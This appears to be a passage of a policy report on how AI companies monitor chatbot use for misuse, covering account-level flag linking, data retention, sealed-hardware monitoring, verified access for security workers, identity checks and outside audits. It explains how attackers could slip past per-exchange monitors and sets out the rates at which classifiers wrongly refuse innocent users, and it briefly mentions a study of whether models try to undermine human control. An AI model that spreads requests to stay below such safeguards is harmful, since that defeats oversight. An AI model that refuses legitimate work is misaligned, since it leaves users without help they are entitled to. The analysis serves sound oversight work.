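According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so scoring each exchange and immediately discarding it isn't enough. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that the wider context helps distinguish legitimate work from misuse. Linking exchanges could therefore clear some innocent users as well as expose attackers.

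Some published cases support the companies. In the dating-app case, no single exchange revealed the deception, and investigators found the platform behind the chikungunya request only by looking beyond the blocked messages. But these cases don't show what share of serious misuse a monitor would miss if it checked each exchange separately.

Suppose an attacker makes 50 requests that look almost routine, and the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each one. If the company only refuses flagged requests, the attacker still gets about 45 answers. If it investigates every account with at least three flags, it has an 89% chance of investigating the attacker. But at the 6.71% error rate from Google's test, the same rule would also investigate about two-thirds of innocent security workers who asked 50 questions each. Both figures assume flags are independent. Linking flags by account is a good way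 to choose accounts for careful review, but a poor basis for automatic bans.

The argument for linking chats is also stronger for short retention than for long retention. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models so that it could look for patterns, yet it may keep safety scores from flagged chats for seven years. Some attacks take longer than a month to prepare, but a six-year-old score would probably add little.

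Anthropic's exceptions suggest that it can sometimes do without linking. After many customers in regulated industries objected to the 30-day retention rule, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention until a new system was ready. Anthropic can identify these businesses, so they probably pose less risk than anonymous accounts, but it warns that attackers steal business customers' login details.

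### Refusing an answer without keeping a record

The least intrusive design would only block answers. The software would score each exchange in memory, block the answer if necessary, and delete the score. It could count each day's refusals without recording whose requests it had blocked.

If the company blocked flagged exchanges without keeping a record, a security worker's false flags could never add up to a ban. But an attacker could keep trying, and the company would have no lead to investigate. It would also have no record to check if an innocent user complained about a refusal. It could let users attach the blocked exchange to their complaint, so that they decided whether anyone read it.

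A company could instead delete only the scores of exchanges that it didn't flag. In Anthropic's December 2025 trial, this would have removed the scores of 99.95% of exchanges. The company would still miss someone whose requests each scored just below the threshold. It could also give the flags it kept less weight as they aged. If a flag lost half its weight every 30 days, it would have less than 2% of its original weight after six months.

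OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not announced either design for ordinary chatbot users. Even a zero-retention contract may not cover classifier scores. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs, normally for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their "customer content" left out of these logs, but OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, so it is less clear that the scores are left out too.

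### Monitoring in sealed hardware

Confidential computing would let a company link a user's conversations without letting its staff browse them. The hardware keeps data encrypted in the processor's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. Remote attestation lets another computer check which program is running before it sends any data. A monitor running on this hardware could compare a month of someone's conversations and release only the ones it flagged.

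Users would be protected from curious employees and from some data breaches. The false positive rate would stay the same if the company used the same probe and threshold. Investigators could no longer search old conversations for accomplices or for a threat that nobody had anticipated.

Attestation can prove which program is running, but not that the program is fair. Someone independent would still have to inspect the probe, and again after each update. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates and appeals among the challenges of such systems. Appeals are difficult because a reviewer can't judge a conversation the system is designed to hide unless the user agrees to release it.

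### Zero-retention contracts for businesses

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing applies some of these ideas to business customers. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes how it works. When a safety classifier or sampling rule selects an exchange, the software encrypts it and stores it in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. Its automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, and its staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

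OpenAI can still take action against the customer based on that alert. The customer can investigate using its own records and choose what to share in an appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review. OpenAI began introducing the system in September 2026 and hasn't said whether its classifiers include activation probes.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can also store data in the customer's cloud account, but it sends flags to the customer for review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then has to provide staff to handle the alerts. Review by the customer should work well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but it would do much less if the customer itself were the attacker.

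Both systems protect the business more than the user. An employee whose question about malware triggers a false flag may now have to explain the question to the employer's security team, which has more power over the employee's life than Anthropic does.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer after giving written notice. Under its strictest alternative to zero retention, staff may investigate or prevent severe risks by reading exchanges that classifiers have flagged. Ordinary users would benefit from a similar rule that lets the company watch someone more closely only if it has a specific reason and tells them. The company would have to delay the notice when telling a suspect could help an attack.

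Consumers do not currently have the protection of zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company already kept consumer conversations before June. The businesses that obtained zero retention had lawyers, regulators and large contracts to bargain with.

### Studying misuse in aggregate

A company can also study patterns of use without singling out individual users. Anthropic described a system that does this, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, and the software groups similar summaries. The system then describes each group and leaves out those that are too small. An analyst might learn that many people are asking for help with tax forms, without seeing any of their conversations.

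Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that existing classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés and discussions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A company could use this method to find groups of innocent users whom a probe often flags.

But a system that hides small groups will also hide a lone attacker. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a successor to Clio called Urania, which uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result. The stronger that limit, the less the result can reveal about a single dangerous user. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran a version of Clio that kept results linked to accounts. Aggregate analysis can improve a monitor and show where misuse is growing, but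 stopping a particular person requires another tool.

### Verified access for professionals

Verified-access programmes reduce wrongful refusals by collecting more information about users. They are the companies' main answer to security workers who need help that ordinary users can't get. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the programme Daybreak. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages:

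| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Daybreak Blue, for similar work |
| Open only to organisations | Red Team Access for authorised attack testing, and Specialized Access for systems such as power grids | Daybreak Red, for advanced authorised testing |
| Identity checks on individuals | Physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity verification and a physical security key |
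| Data retention | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption | Zero retention not included by default |
| Still forbidden | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and other harms | Work on systems without the owner's permission, among other abuses |

OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes government ID, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Organisations have to prove more than individuals do. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a company's internal testing team must show evidence of its security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized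 Access.

Individuals gain less from approval on OpenAI's newest models than on Anthropic's. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for users without Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. Anthropic's Defense Access covers its newest Mythos model, though members can still be blocked by mistake. In an email to one member, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and said its team would review the specific block. In its published guidance, Anthropic doesn't offer ordinary users this kind of review when an answer is refused.

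These programmes can make mistakes too. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual members. It apologised but made them apply again, with no guarantee of approval. If someone fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. In an unverified complaint on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said OpenAI had turned them down even though they had passed the identity check, and that Anthropic had approved them instantly.

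OpenAI also created a special access programme for life scientists when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Approved customers could get detailed answers on biology that has both helpful and harmful uses, while OpenAI continued to block help with weapons. OpenAI considered each applicant's purpose and biosafety and security controls. A university laboratory can document these much more easily than a vet working alone.

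Many people with a legitimate need don't fit any of these programmes. Anthropic's security programme excludes free accounts, and OpenAI's excludes people under 18 and some regions. Someone researching government spyware may not want to give a company their passport. The man asking about his father's chickens has no profession to verify. If a company lets professionals through and then makes its monitor stricter for everyone else, these people will be worse off.

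Verification can provide some of the evidence about a user's purpose that a probe lacks, but OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that identity checks won't prevent all misuse, so both companies keep monitoring verified users. These users usually give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals. That is a reasonable choice for a security firm, but it would be a bad rule for everyone who asks a sensitive question.

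### Identity checks on ordinary users

In April 2026 Anthropic described identity checks for some ordinary users as well. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two versions of Anthropic's help page. It shows that Anthropic may ask users for a physical government ID and a selfie when they use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety reasons. Anthropic does not specify whether a misuse flag can prompt a request.

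A contractor called Persona collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal, and says it doesn't use them to train its models. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

Identity checks could make bans much more effective, because a banned attacker could no longer return simply by opening another account. The operator in the chikungunya case was back within days. But the same checks would make a wrongful ban harder to escape. A company should strengthen its appeals process before linking bans to people's identities.

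OpenAI has begun using age prediction on consumer ChatGPT accounts, according to its statement in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the settings for under-18s, which adults can remove by verifying their age. This is meant to protect children, but some adults will have to prove their age because the software misclassified them. OpenAI does not specify in the statement whether the prediction uses activations.

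### Oversight without extra user data

Some improvements would require no new information about users. A company could publish false positive rates for groups such as biologists, security workers and speakers of different languages, with separate figures for refusals, bans and police reports. It could measure wrongful refusals with test questions, and wrongful bans by reviewing a random sample of bans.

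Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* comes closest to giving the share of innocent users flagged, but its error rates come from tests rather than live use. Anthropic's appeal totals and OpenAI's 2024 accuracy figure don't give that share.

An outside auditor could test a monitor by sending it questions that experts have already judged harmless. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 questions from vets and 1,000 about cooking, and the monitor blocks 67 of the vets' questions and 7 of the cooking questions. The true block rate for the vets' questions is probably between 5% and 8.5%, so chance would not explain the gap. The company would also need to show the auditor any silent flags on the test accounts, which would expose no real user's data. It would have to exempt those accounts from bans without giving the monitor any input that identifies them as tests.

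Independent researchers have already tested refusals this way in biology, but they can't see silent flags. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that could give outsiders better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, which is a different question from whether monitors wrongly flag users.

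NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot seems much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman promised. A similar arrangement could still work for misuse monitors if the assessors could choose their own test questions and publish the results. ChatGPT's new status under the Digital Services Act will also require independent audits, though these may not examine individual classifiers.

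Companies could also limit the subjects that new probes cover. They could publish a list of permitted subjects, announce additions in advance, and have someone outside the safety team approve each one. In an emergency, they could add a probe immediately and let it expire after 90 days unless the reviewer approved it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have named some of the subjects their probes cover, but none is known to have accepted a binding limit. Users could check the list to see whether the company had added political speech, and an attacker would learn little from an entry such as "biological weapons" if the company kept the probe's examples and threshold secret.
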